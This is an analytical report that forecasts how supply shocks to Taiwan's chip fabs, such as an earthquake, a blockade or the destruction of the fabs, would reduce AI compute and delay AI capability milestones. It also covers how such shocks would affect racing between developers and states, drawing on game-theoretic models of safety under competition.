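TSMC's Arizona site supplies Apple with 100 million chips a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). If each chip measures about 100 square millimetres, a wafer yields around 560 good chips, so Apple's order takes some 180,000 wafers. That is about 5 per cent of the 3.8 million advanced wafers the world made in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. In an emergency, AI chip designers could bid for some of Apple's wafers.

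TSMC's Arizona production also depends on Taiwan, which it is meant to back up. In January 2026 Stratechery noted that TSMC still had to send its Arizona chips to Taiwan for packaging and testing. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) found that most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers had no plants in Arizona. TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan, but in Arizona equipment failed at a gas plant run by the supplier Linde, and impure gas reached the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars.

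South Korea's main contribution is memory. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of the world's 5 nm-and-below capacity at 85 to 95 per cent, which leaves other manufacturers, mainly Samsung and Intel, with between 190,000 and 570,000 wafers a year. NVIDIA couldn't quickly move its designs to them, because getting a chip to work on another company's process takes years. Japan has less to offer, since in late 2025 TSMC's Kumamoto plant was making 28 and 16 nm chips, several generations too old for AI processors, and a more advanced second phase was still at the planning stage.

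Packaging capacity is harder to replace than logic capacity. TSMC's CoWoS capacity should reach 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, nearly all of it in Taiwan. In July, Taiwan's government approved a $20 billion TSMC investment in another Arizona fab and an advanced packaging plant (Han, 2026, *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion*). Samsung, Intel and the packaging company Amkor can do similar work elsewhere, but Epoch AI's capacity figures don't cover them. As a rough guess, about 5 per cent of the AI chip supply would remain in the first year after losing Taiwan.

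Estimates of how long it takes to build a fab vary because they cover different stages of the work. Wei says two to three years, CNAS says two to four and sometimes longer, and Epoch AI allows four to five, including permits and the ramp to full output. Upgrading an existing fab takes about two years, partly because ASML needs 12 to 18 months to deliver its machines. Getting permits takes about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan.

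Money can shorten construction, but staffing is a harder limit. TSMC has more than 83,000 employees, and 87 per cent of them work in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues point out that only a limited number of Taiwanese engineers are available to start up a fab abroad. If a war killed or trapped those engineers, TSMC would equip new fabs in Arizona faster than it could find people to run the tools.

### An earthquake, a blockade and the loss of the fabs

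Each case below starts from a stock of 100, which represents the 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and assumes that without a shock the stock would grow by a factor of 2.6 each year.

**An earthquake at one site.** Suppose an earthquake stops the Tainan plants for three months and destroys every unfinished wafer, which takes another three months to replace. If the plants make 60 per cent of the world's advanced logic chips, deliveries fall by that share from the third month to the ninth. If AI designers normally use half of all advanced logic chips and can outbid phone makers for those still being made, they lose a fifth of their deliveries. If contracts or governments prevent them from outbidding phone makers, they lose 60 per cent. Both cases assume that factories elsewhere keep expanding.

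A five-month blockade gives developers almost no warning. After an earthquake, chips that have already left the fab keep shipping for weeks, but a blockade traps them on the island with the packaging plants, so deliveries stop almost immediately. In the mild version, the plants shut down safely, lose five months of output, and expand as planned. In the severe version, power failures ruin unfinished wafers, which raises the loss to eight months of output, and capacity doesn't grow during those months because foreign toolmakers can't deliver.

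Any HBM that South Korean plants stockpiled during a blockade would help the recovery only if TSMC had spare packaging capacity. With 10 per cent spare, TSMC would need 50 months to make up five months of lost output.

If Taiwan's leading fabs were destroyed, deliveries would fall to 5 per cent of their pre-war rate in the first year, then recover to 20 per cent in the second, 50 per cent in the third and 100 per cent in the fourth. This forecast is a judgement, and it assumes that the other plants run at full capacity and that governments pay whatever new fabs cost.

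| Case | Stock after 1 year | Stock after 2 years | Delay after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 260 | 676 | None |
| Earthquake, AI designers outbid others | 244 | 660 | About 9 days |
| Earthquake, no outbidding | 213 | 629 | Just under 1 month |
| Blockade, mild | 211 | 627 | Just under 1 month |
| Blockade, severe | 138 | 358 | 8 months |
| Destruction of the fabs | 105 | 124 | 21 months |

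A severe earthquake and a mild blockade do about the same damage. The two versions of the blockade differ by much more, mainly because only one halts expansion. A forecaster with limited time should therefore study whether toolmakers could still deliver during a blockade before refining the estimate of its length by a few weeks.

In the destruction case the delay keeps growing. After four years the stock is 267, a level it would otherwise have reached in just over one year, so developers are about three years behind. Counting worn-out chips would make the delay longer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves retirements out of its stock because rapid growth makes them unimportant, but they would matter once growth slowed. Chips sold before the end of 2025 make up 38 per cent of the 2026 stock. If chips lasted only four years, all of those would be gone by the end of 2029. Operators would try to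 run them for longer, as Meta already plans to do with some of its older data centres.

### Who gets the chips that remain

Suppose a shock freezes deliveries and expansion for six months, so the stock of compute grows from 100 units to 161 over a year instead of to 260. Suppose too that the five leading developers use 40 per cent of the stock and expected to keep that share, growing from 40 units to 104. They could still reach 104 by taking all 61 units of new compute and another 3 from other users. Everyone else would have 57 units, down from 60 and far below the 156 they expected. The leaders could therefore avoid almost all of the shock's effect if other users accepted a year without growth.

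Some developers could replace lost compute more easily than others. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google can move chips from its cloud customers or its advertising systems to DeepMind if its contracts allow. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute, so they would have to outbid other customers and rely on suppliers that also develop AI. Such transfers can be large. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic a whole data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year.

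A developer can also protect its research by taking compute from its own customers. Suppose a developer starts with 100 units, split equally between research and serving users, and planned to have 130 units for each after a year. If it gets only 161 units in total and still gives research the planned 130, it has 31 left for users, 38 per cent less than the 50 they have now.

Few companies would go that far, because users pay for much of the compute and demand is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, was rising about tenfold a year, while supply was rising three- to fourfold. CNAS lists the milder options: tighter usage limits, higher prices, a worse product, smaller models or less research. Anthropic had already tightened limits at peak hours by spring 2026, without any supply shock.

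Large training runs are the easiest use of compute to protect from a supply shock. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, so a developer could finish its next big model on schedule by running fewer experiments.

The supply of other users' chips that frontier developers could take in a shock is shrinking. OpenAI and Anthropic held perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of running compute at the end of 2025, and both are growing faster than the industry. If their combined share starts at 20 per cent and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they would hold 40 per cent after about two and a half years and 80 per cent within five. In a 2027 shock they could take chips from many other users, but by 2031 there might be almost no other users to take them from.

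### Which baseline to subtract from

Every loss above depends on how much compute developers would have had without the shock. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that total capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. The latest figure is 2.6, and there are good reasons to expect less. Starting from 52 million H100-equivalents, the choice has a large effect on the forecast for the end of 2028:

| Growth per year | Stock at end of 2028 | Loss from a six-month freeze |
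|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 566 million | 45% |
| 2.6 times | 352 million | 38% |
| 2 times | 208 million | 29% |

Lowering the assumed annual growth factor from 2.6 to 2 reduces the two-year forecast by 41 per cent, more than a six-month freeze of the whole industry would. When growth is slower, a freeze reduces compute by a smaller percentage, but developers take longer to outgrow a loss of chips. If only the chips are lost, the stock is about two months behind after two years if it doubles annually, and less than one month behind if it triples.

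The case for a slowdown depends on lead times, the delay between planning a project and using the result. Epoch AI argues that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands takes about six months, and building a very large data centre takes two or three years. Larger projects require new fabs. Investors want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next, so longer lead times slow each round. On the trend at the time, a trillion-dollar cluster would have arrived around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

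Epoch AI concedes that the effect might be half as large, since xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. The evidence from OpenAI so far suggests a larger effect. The lead-time argument assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing by about 2.2 times a year, based on spending up to mid-2025. OpenAI has since planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure.

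Growth in the world's total AI compute is more likely to slow than growth at a single company, which can take a larger share of the total. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have no more of other users' compute to absorb, quadrupling their own each year would require AI investment to more than double annually, from about $1 trillion in 2027. TSMC's capital spending, at up to $64 billion for 2026, is rising far more slowly. For the world total, annual growth of around 2.3 to 2.6 times in 2027, falling towards 2 times by 2029, seems a more defensible baseline than extending the recent trend.

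Baselines also differ in what they count. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* counts only chips at least a quarter as efficient as an H100. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents, which depends heavily on memory and on links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in the same year that raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster has to measure the baseline and the loss in the same unit, and should expect a memory shortage to cause a larger loss in the agent-based measure.

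### What a fat tail does to the forecast

The forecast assumes that, without shocks, the stock at the end of 2028 has a median of 352 million and follows a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a ratio scale. Its 80 per cent range corresponds to growth of about 2.0 to 3.3 times a year. The annual chances estimated earlier are 1 per cent for an earthquake that disables a site, 2 per cent for an invasion that destroys the fabs, and 4 per cent for a blockade without an invasion. The forecast uses the severe versions of the earthquake and the blockade, and each future contains at most one shock, at the start of either 2027 or 2028. The chance of a shock over the two years is 1 − 0.93² = 13.5 per cent.

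| Stock at end of 2028 | Without shocks | With shocks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 579 million | 563 million | −3% |
| Mean | 379 million | 354 million | −7% |
| Median | 352 million | 331 million | −6% |
| 10th percentile | 213 million | 175 million | −18% |
| 1st percentile | 142 million | 62 million | −56% |

The shocks barely change the top of the range but lower the bottom a lot. The median changes only because the baseline is uncertain. If growth were known to be exactly 2.6 times, the median would stay at 352 million, since six futures in seven contain no shock, but the mean would still fall by 7 per cent. A single "expected" figure of 354 million obscures how large the downside is. A forecaster who thought an invasion had just begun would have to cut the two-year forecast by about 80 per cent.

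The invasion has less than a 4 per cent chance of happening over the two years but accounts for about two-fifths of the fall in the mean. The blockade accounts for most of the rest, and the earthquake for almost none. Doubling all the chances would increase the fall from 7 per cent to about 13 per cent, so the 7 per cent estimate is about as uncertain as the chances themselves.

Whether a median forecast should include a shock also depends on its horizon. At 7 per cent a year, the chance of at least one such shock is 30 per cent over five years and 52 per cent over ten. A median forecast for 2028 can reasonably leave shocks out and show them in the range, but one for 2036 should include a shock.

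## Translating lost compute into delayed AI progress

A forecaster might expect a severe blockade to leave the stock of AI chips eight months behind. Estimating how long that would delay a particular AI capability requires a model of how capability depends on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a simple one in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

One measure of AI capability is *time horizon*, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon for software tasks at 50 per cent success doubled about every seven months.

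### How the model works

The model divides a developer's research compute into C, which goes into training runs, and E, which goes into experiments. A is an algorithmic multiplier. If better methods let a developer get the same result from a third of the compute, A has tripled. The time horizon Y depends on A and C multiplied together:

Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve according to a standard equation from the economics of research:

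dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises. λ measures how much extra experimental compute helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a developer with a fixed set of chips adds the same amount to A every year, which is a smaller and smaller percentage of the total. Steady percentage growth therefore needs ever more experiments, and over time A settles at

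growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

All these growth rates are logarithmic, so something that multiplies by 2.6 every year grows at ln(2.6) = 0.96. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from a 1 per cent rise in training compute, with methods unchanged. OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates up to 2025, and Whitfill and colleagues infer from this that γ is constant. If so, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

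They put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI's λ/β. With those values, doubling both kinds of compute eventually multiplies A by 1.9 and effective compute (A × C) by 3.9, which lengthens the time horizon by about 85 per cent.

One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030 and assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–30 rate. In this forecast, compute grows at roughly its old pace until about 2028 and then slows. AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implies. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years.

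The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress they require falls in the slow period. Suppose growth drops to a third of its old rate two years from now. A milestone that was three years away then has one year of progress left, which takes three years at the slower rate, so it arrives two years late. A milestone that was four years away arrives four years late.

### Testing the link between compute and time horizon

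Steady trends in both compute and AI progress are weak evidence that one causes the other. The number of AI researchers and the money spent on them also grew steadily over the same period, and either would have fitted the trend in AI progress just as well.

Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 both come in several sizes. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for each family. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores but measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

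A shared slope explained 90.6 per cent of the variation across 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The trend flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama sizes on the same amount of text, so some sizes used their compute more efficiently than others. Replacing actual compute with the amount an efficiently trained model would have needed to reach the same training loss raised the share of variation explained to 94.9 per cent.

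Returns to compute may still diminish somewhat. A curve that allowed for this fitted slightly better, at 97.2 per cent, and forecast much longer delays, with the one-week horizon arriving seven years late instead of two. If returns are diminishing, the main results understate how much a compute slowdown would delay progress.

Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, since it covers only two model families. It also tests only half of the theory. Comparing models with identical methods shows what compute does when A is fixed, but not whether A depends on experimental compute. Most of the disagreement about shocks is about the second question.

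### One-off losses and lasting slowdowns

If the whole model is right, a delay in compute eventually delays capability by the same amount. An eight-month delay in chip supply, for example, eventually puts capability eight months behind too. Because γ cancels out, a forecaster can work out the delay from a one-off loss without knowing γ.

A lasting slowdown is different, because the delay grows with the distance to the milestone. Halving a growth rate of 2.6 times a year means growth of √2.6, or 1.6 times a year. With a seven-month doubling time before the shock, the model gives:

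| Further doublings of the time horizon | No shock | Six months without compute growth | Growth rate halved for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 months | 20 months | 28 months |
| 4 | 28 months | 34 months | 56 months |
| 8 | 56 months | 62 months | 112 months |

If compute growth falls to half its usual rate for two years and then recovers, every later milestone arrives one year late. Smaller slowdowns also matter. If compute grows 2 times a year instead of 2.6, each further gain in the time horizon takes 38 per cent longer. After sixteen months, this slowdown has delayed progress as much as a freeze of about four and a half months would.

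Algorithms lag behind compute, but the table treats them as adjusting instantly. Researchers keep running experiments on the chips they have during a six-month freeze, so if β is 1 and the other values are as above, A still rises by 45 per cent, compared with 57 per cent without the freeze. Developers are only about three and a half months behind when compute growth restarts. The gap widens to about five months a year later and approaches six after that, because the experiments they couldn't run would have led to further improvements.

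### Whether algorithms need more chips

In the basic model, experimental compute (E) is the only input to research. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that includes researchers' labour (L), where the input is E^(1−α) × L^α. They set α to 0.67 and assumed that OpenAI's staff kept growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. Halving compute growth then reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

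That result depends on how fast compute was growing in the first place. If it was growing 2.6 times a year, the same formula gives a fall of 40 per cent. The result also depends on labour growing slowly, and AI systems now do part of the research. Suppose they made effective research labour grow tenfold a year:

| Assumption about research | Progress left if compute growth halves | Progress left if compute stops growing |
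|---|---|---|
| Compute is the only input | 50% | 0 |
| Labour grows 1.6 times a year | 60% | 19% |
| Labour grows 10 times a year | 77% | 54% |

These are long-run growth rates as a share of growth before the shock. The figures in the last row are probably too high. AI researchers run on chips, so a shortage limits how many a developer can run, although better methods let each chip run more of them. The formula also assumes that labour can replace experiments without limit, but extra labour would eventually stop helping if every new idea requires some minimum amount of compute.

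With enough AI labour, progress could accelerate even if the number of chips never changed, which researchers call a *software intelligence explosion*. Whether this happens depends on r, the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research inputs. If r is above 1, each round of improvement produces a larger one, and if it is below 1, the process fades. Whitfill and colleagues assume no such explosion, so their forecast would stop applying if one began. A supply shock after that point would affect software progress much less.

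Evidence from Anthropic suggests that compute growth limits progress less than the basic model implies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026), progress there had roughly doubled in speed while training compute had grown no faster than before, and METR guessed that AI was the main reason.

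Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, takes this as evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without faster compute growth. He still finds it plausible that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. A rapid rise in experimental compute could also have produced the same speed-up, because algorithms depend on it in the Whitfill model. Outsiders can't check whether it did, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

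*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread by a pseudonymous writer, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced *reasoning models*, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company had a single jump, so Anthropic's could come from the same change of method a year later rather than from AI systems doing research.

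On either account, capability sped up without a matching rise in compute growth. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also found that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the time-horizon trend sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. If horizon growth were proportional to compute growth, that 40 per cent speed-up would have required compute growth to rise from, say, 2.6 times a year to 3.8 times. Instead, world compute growth slowed over that period, though some leading developers' own compute may have grown faster.

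In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of capability growth in recent years. By Anthropic's own figures, it trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest models could have used more, since the figure covers only "most" of them.

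About 32,000 H100s could finish a run of that size in three months, given that each performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. Epoch AI estimated the compute Anthropic owned or rented at 1.19 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. The run would use under 3 per cent of that, so even a severe shock would leave enough chips for it.

Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent if most of the compute goes into finding algorithms and relatively little into the final training run. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

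This leaves a wide range for the effect of a shock. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The table applies that rate to the compute losses forecast earlier for two years after the shock. One column assumes that algorithms keep improving at the sixfold rate whatever happens to chips, and the other assumes that their improvement depends entirely on compute.

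| Shock | Delay if algorithms are unaffected | Delay if algorithms depend on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Blockade, mild | About 10 days | Just under 1 month |
| Blockade, severe | 3 months | 8 months |
| Destruction of Taiwan's leading fabs | 7 months | 21 months |

The most defensible estimate lies between the columns. For the loss of the fabs, a delay of about 12 to 18 months seems reasonable at the two-year mark, and a longer one after that because the compute gap keeps growing. That range is closer to the compute-dependent column because even the companies that credit algorithms with most of their progress say that research depends on chips.

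### What OpenAI's loss record adds

The best public data on recent algorithmic progress come from OpenAI. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Researchers measure its *loss*, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A lower loss means better prediction. At a loss of 0.91, the model gives the right token a typical probability of 40 per cent, since e^(−0.91) = 0.40.

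In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of OpenAI's models since 2022 on a fixed set of the company's own code that the models had not trained on. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Later models have scored below 0.8, and Pachocki reports that one at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about a year at the later one.

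If better methods produced that acceleration without many more chips, a supply shock would delay progress less than the Whitfill model predicts. The record plots loss against dates, so it can't be used to tell whether this is the case. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would separate the contribution of larger runs from that of better methods.

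Some of the acceleration could also come from how OpenAI measured it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it admits that the test set is small. The post expresses doubt that this explains the result.

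Loss is also a partial measure of capability. It barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, although OpenAI's models improved greatly in that period through reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. In 2026, loss fell sharply, but broader capability indexes showed no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR researchers' hypothesis that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. A sevenfold faster fall in loss therefore does not imply sevenfold faster growth in time horizon.

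### Catch-up growth

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, gives a less dramatic explanation of OpenAI's curve. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers went on finding improvements. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of research at once and then use chips it had accumulated for several larger runs in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but regards it as the explanation that others have to beat.

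*Catch-up growth* would be a period of unusually fast progress after a shortage, when developers apply the methods they developed during it to a renewed supply of chips. Suppose that compute normally grows 2.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.5-fold, so effective compute grows 6.5-fold. If a shock stops compute growth for a year while algorithms improve at their usual rate, effective compute grows only 2.5-fold, which leaves developers about six months behind where they would have been without the shock.

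If suppliers deliver the whole backlog of chips within three months, developers make nine months of progress in that time and recover completely. If deliveries only resume at their old growth rate, progress returns to its normal speed and the six-month gap remains. Catch-up growth therefore requires both continued research and faster chip deliveries than usual.

AI progress is likely to catch up after a mild blockade, when factories have kept expanding and finished chips are waiting in Taiwan, but unlikely to catch up if the fabs are destroyed. OpenAI's experience in 2026 resembles the mild case, because the company already had the chips by the time it learned to use them. We also can't tell whether OpenAI fully caught up, since nobody knows what its loss would have been without the two-year stall. More data will help to explain the fast decline in loss. If the decline came from stored-up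 research, it should slow once OpenAI has used that research up, whereas a speed-up from AI researchers should continue.

Some techniques make the rebound larger because they help very little in small training runs and a lot in big ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson uses an invented example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is a real example. Its advantage over the design it replaced grows with scale, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

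During a shortage, such techniques contribute less than they could, and researchers may discard some of them after disappointing small tests. The techniques become more valuable when chips return. For the same reason, progress on a fixed number of chips should be slower than past figures suggest. In another of Davidson's illustrations, a year's new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient when measured at the new year's scale and 2.5 times at the old one. At those rates, a year without compute growth would bring about three-quarters of the usual algorithmic progress. He thinks the effect is small in practice, because companies probably measure progress every few months, before compute has grown much.

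Researchers also use "catch-up" for the fall in training compute needed to match a capability that another developer has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that this compute falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, compared with Epoch AI's factor of six. The higher estimates partly reflect a few starting points, such as the largest version of Llama 3.1, that used far more compute than the best methods required. Even at a factor of 16, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take about 6 × 10^24 a year later. A chip shortage would therefore delay new frontier capabilities much more than it would delay other developers in matching existing ones.

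### A small chance of a long delay

A forecast made today has to combine futures with and without a shock. Suppose the yearly risk of a severe shock is 3 per cent, and that such a shock would delay a given milestone by 2.5 years. Over three years the chance of a shock is

1 − 0.97³ = 8.7 per cent, or about 9 per cent

and the mean arrival date moves by 0.087 × 2.5 years, which is 2.6 months.

The median moves less and, as in the compute forecast, wouldn't move at all if the date were otherwise certain. It moves by about six weeks if the forecast already has a standard deviation of one year, and by just over two months if the standard deviation is two years. Forecasters disagree about such dates by years, so none of these shifts would be noticeable.

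The chance of a very late arrival changes much more. With a standard deviation of one year, the chance that the milestone comes more than two years late rises from 2.3 to 8.1 per cent. Someone deciding whether there is time for a five-year safety project should care more about that figure than about the shift in the mean.

The mean shifts by a similar amount under the more detailed risks used to forecast compute. These are a 4 per cent annual chance of a blockade that causes an eight-month delay, a 2 per cent chance of an invasion that causes a three-year delay, and a 1 per cent chance of an earthquake that causes a one-month delay. The chance of a shock over three years rises to about 20 per cent, but the average delay per shock falls to 15 months, so the mean moves by about three months.

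Only shocks that start before the milestone can delay it, and a fab stoppage takes three to five months to affect the stock of running chips, so a forecaster who expects a milestone within a year can almost ignore supply shocks. If the chance of a shock is 3 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 26 per cent, and the mean forecast date for the milestone moves about eight months later.

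### Would war lengthen or shorten timelines?

The forecasters Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders expect an invasion of Taiwan to drastically cut the supply of chips for advanced AI for many years, and the loss of TSMC to delay *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the economy profoundly, by a handful of years. They argue that NVIDIA would have to bid for capacity at Samsung, which would have to get out of its existing contracts. Engineers would then adapt the chip designs, make new masks and solve early production problems while new fabs were built to replace TSMC's volume. Companies might also hesitate to invest while waiting to see whether the war would escalate.

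A critic replied that Samsung was only about one generation behind TSMC and had recently made NVIDIA's chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that they expected a delay and had never claimed AI was impossible without TSMC. They added that a later war might leave less room to switch to Samsung, because by then NVIDIA could already be filling Samsung's production lines too.

Their mechanism still holds, and this report assumes much the same sequence for recovery from the loss of the fabs. It applies best to milestones that need far more compute than exists. Developers can already train some frontier models on a few per cent of the chips they hold. A milestone within reach of the existing stock would be delayed by months, while one that needs ten times as many chips could be delayed by years.

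The opposing view is that a war would make governments spend enough on military AI to outweigh the loss of chips. Traders in a small play-money market, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, put the chance at 18 per cent in late 2025. This estimate deserves little weight because the market pays out only if a war happens, and even then nobody could observe when advanced AI would have arrived in peacetime. One trader argued that a war would probably be too short for the extra research to make up for the chip shortage.

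Money can't buy chips that no factory is making, but a government could pool the ones that already exist. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers together had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. If a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs and Washington pooled the five companies' chips in one project on the same day, after a year the project would have about 40 per cent more compute than OpenAI would have had in peacetime. That advantage would disappear about a year and a half after the fabs were lost, and by the end of the second year the project would have about a third less compute than OpenAI would have had.

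This is close to a best case for acceleration, because it assumes that five rival companies could stop serving most of their customers and merge their work without losing time. On those assumptions, a war could bring forward milestones due in the next year or so and delay later ones. Without pooling, a war would delay nearly all milestones, and the delay would be shortest if AI systems had already taken over much of the research.

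## Judging whether a shock intensifies or slows racing

AI developers race when they move faster and take less care because they fear that a rival will get there first. A supply shock slows them all down, but it doesn't necessarily make them more careful. A developer that receives half the chips it expected might make up the time by testing its next model for two weeks instead of six.

One shock can push the race between AI companies and the race between the United States and China in opposite directions. If a war destroyed Taiwan's leading fabs, companies that own their data centres would gain an advantage over competitors that rent, and some of the renters might drop out, which could make the race between companies less intense. But if Chinese chip plants kept running, the American lead over China would shrink, and a closer contest could make both governments less cautious.

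### How a rival's distance affects safety

Much of the formal work on this question builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so cutting safety helps a team to win. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. The payoffs are:

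- 1 for the winner if its AI is safe
- 1 − e for every other team if the winner's AI is safe
- 0 for everyone in a disaster

Here e is *enmity*. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. The follower therefore has no reason to try as long as

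s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps the follower from trying to overtake it. That level is the lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e), or full safety if Δ is larger than e. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4 and a 60 per cent chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.4 reduces that chance to 20 per cent. With no lead, both teams abandon safety completely.

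In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the top two are usually closer in capability. If teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 0.4 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 73 per cent with two teams and 87 per cent with five. Ignorance can make the race safer. With two teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, the chance falls to 60 per cent.

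In this model the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace that rule with a probability:

P(i wins) = exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ))

Here k is capability minus safety, and m is how *decisive* a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 in k wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 73 per cent if m is 5 and 98 per cent if m is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety improves the odds of winning by more. States that know a rival's capability compete less if the two are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they are close. On balance, openness is safer than secrecy unless the race is very decisive.

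A wider gap can also make a race more dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe argue in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in related work by Stafford, a larger gap lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* for two states choosing whether to pause work on superintelligence. Near parity, both race unless they think a loss of control would be very harmful. With a larger gap, the leader may pause while the laggard races for a small chance to overtake.

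There is little experimental support for the effect of falling behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants who chose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves paid more but raised the chance of a setback at the end. Neither preregistered hypothesis was supported. A higher maximum risk made no significant difference, and players' attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices.

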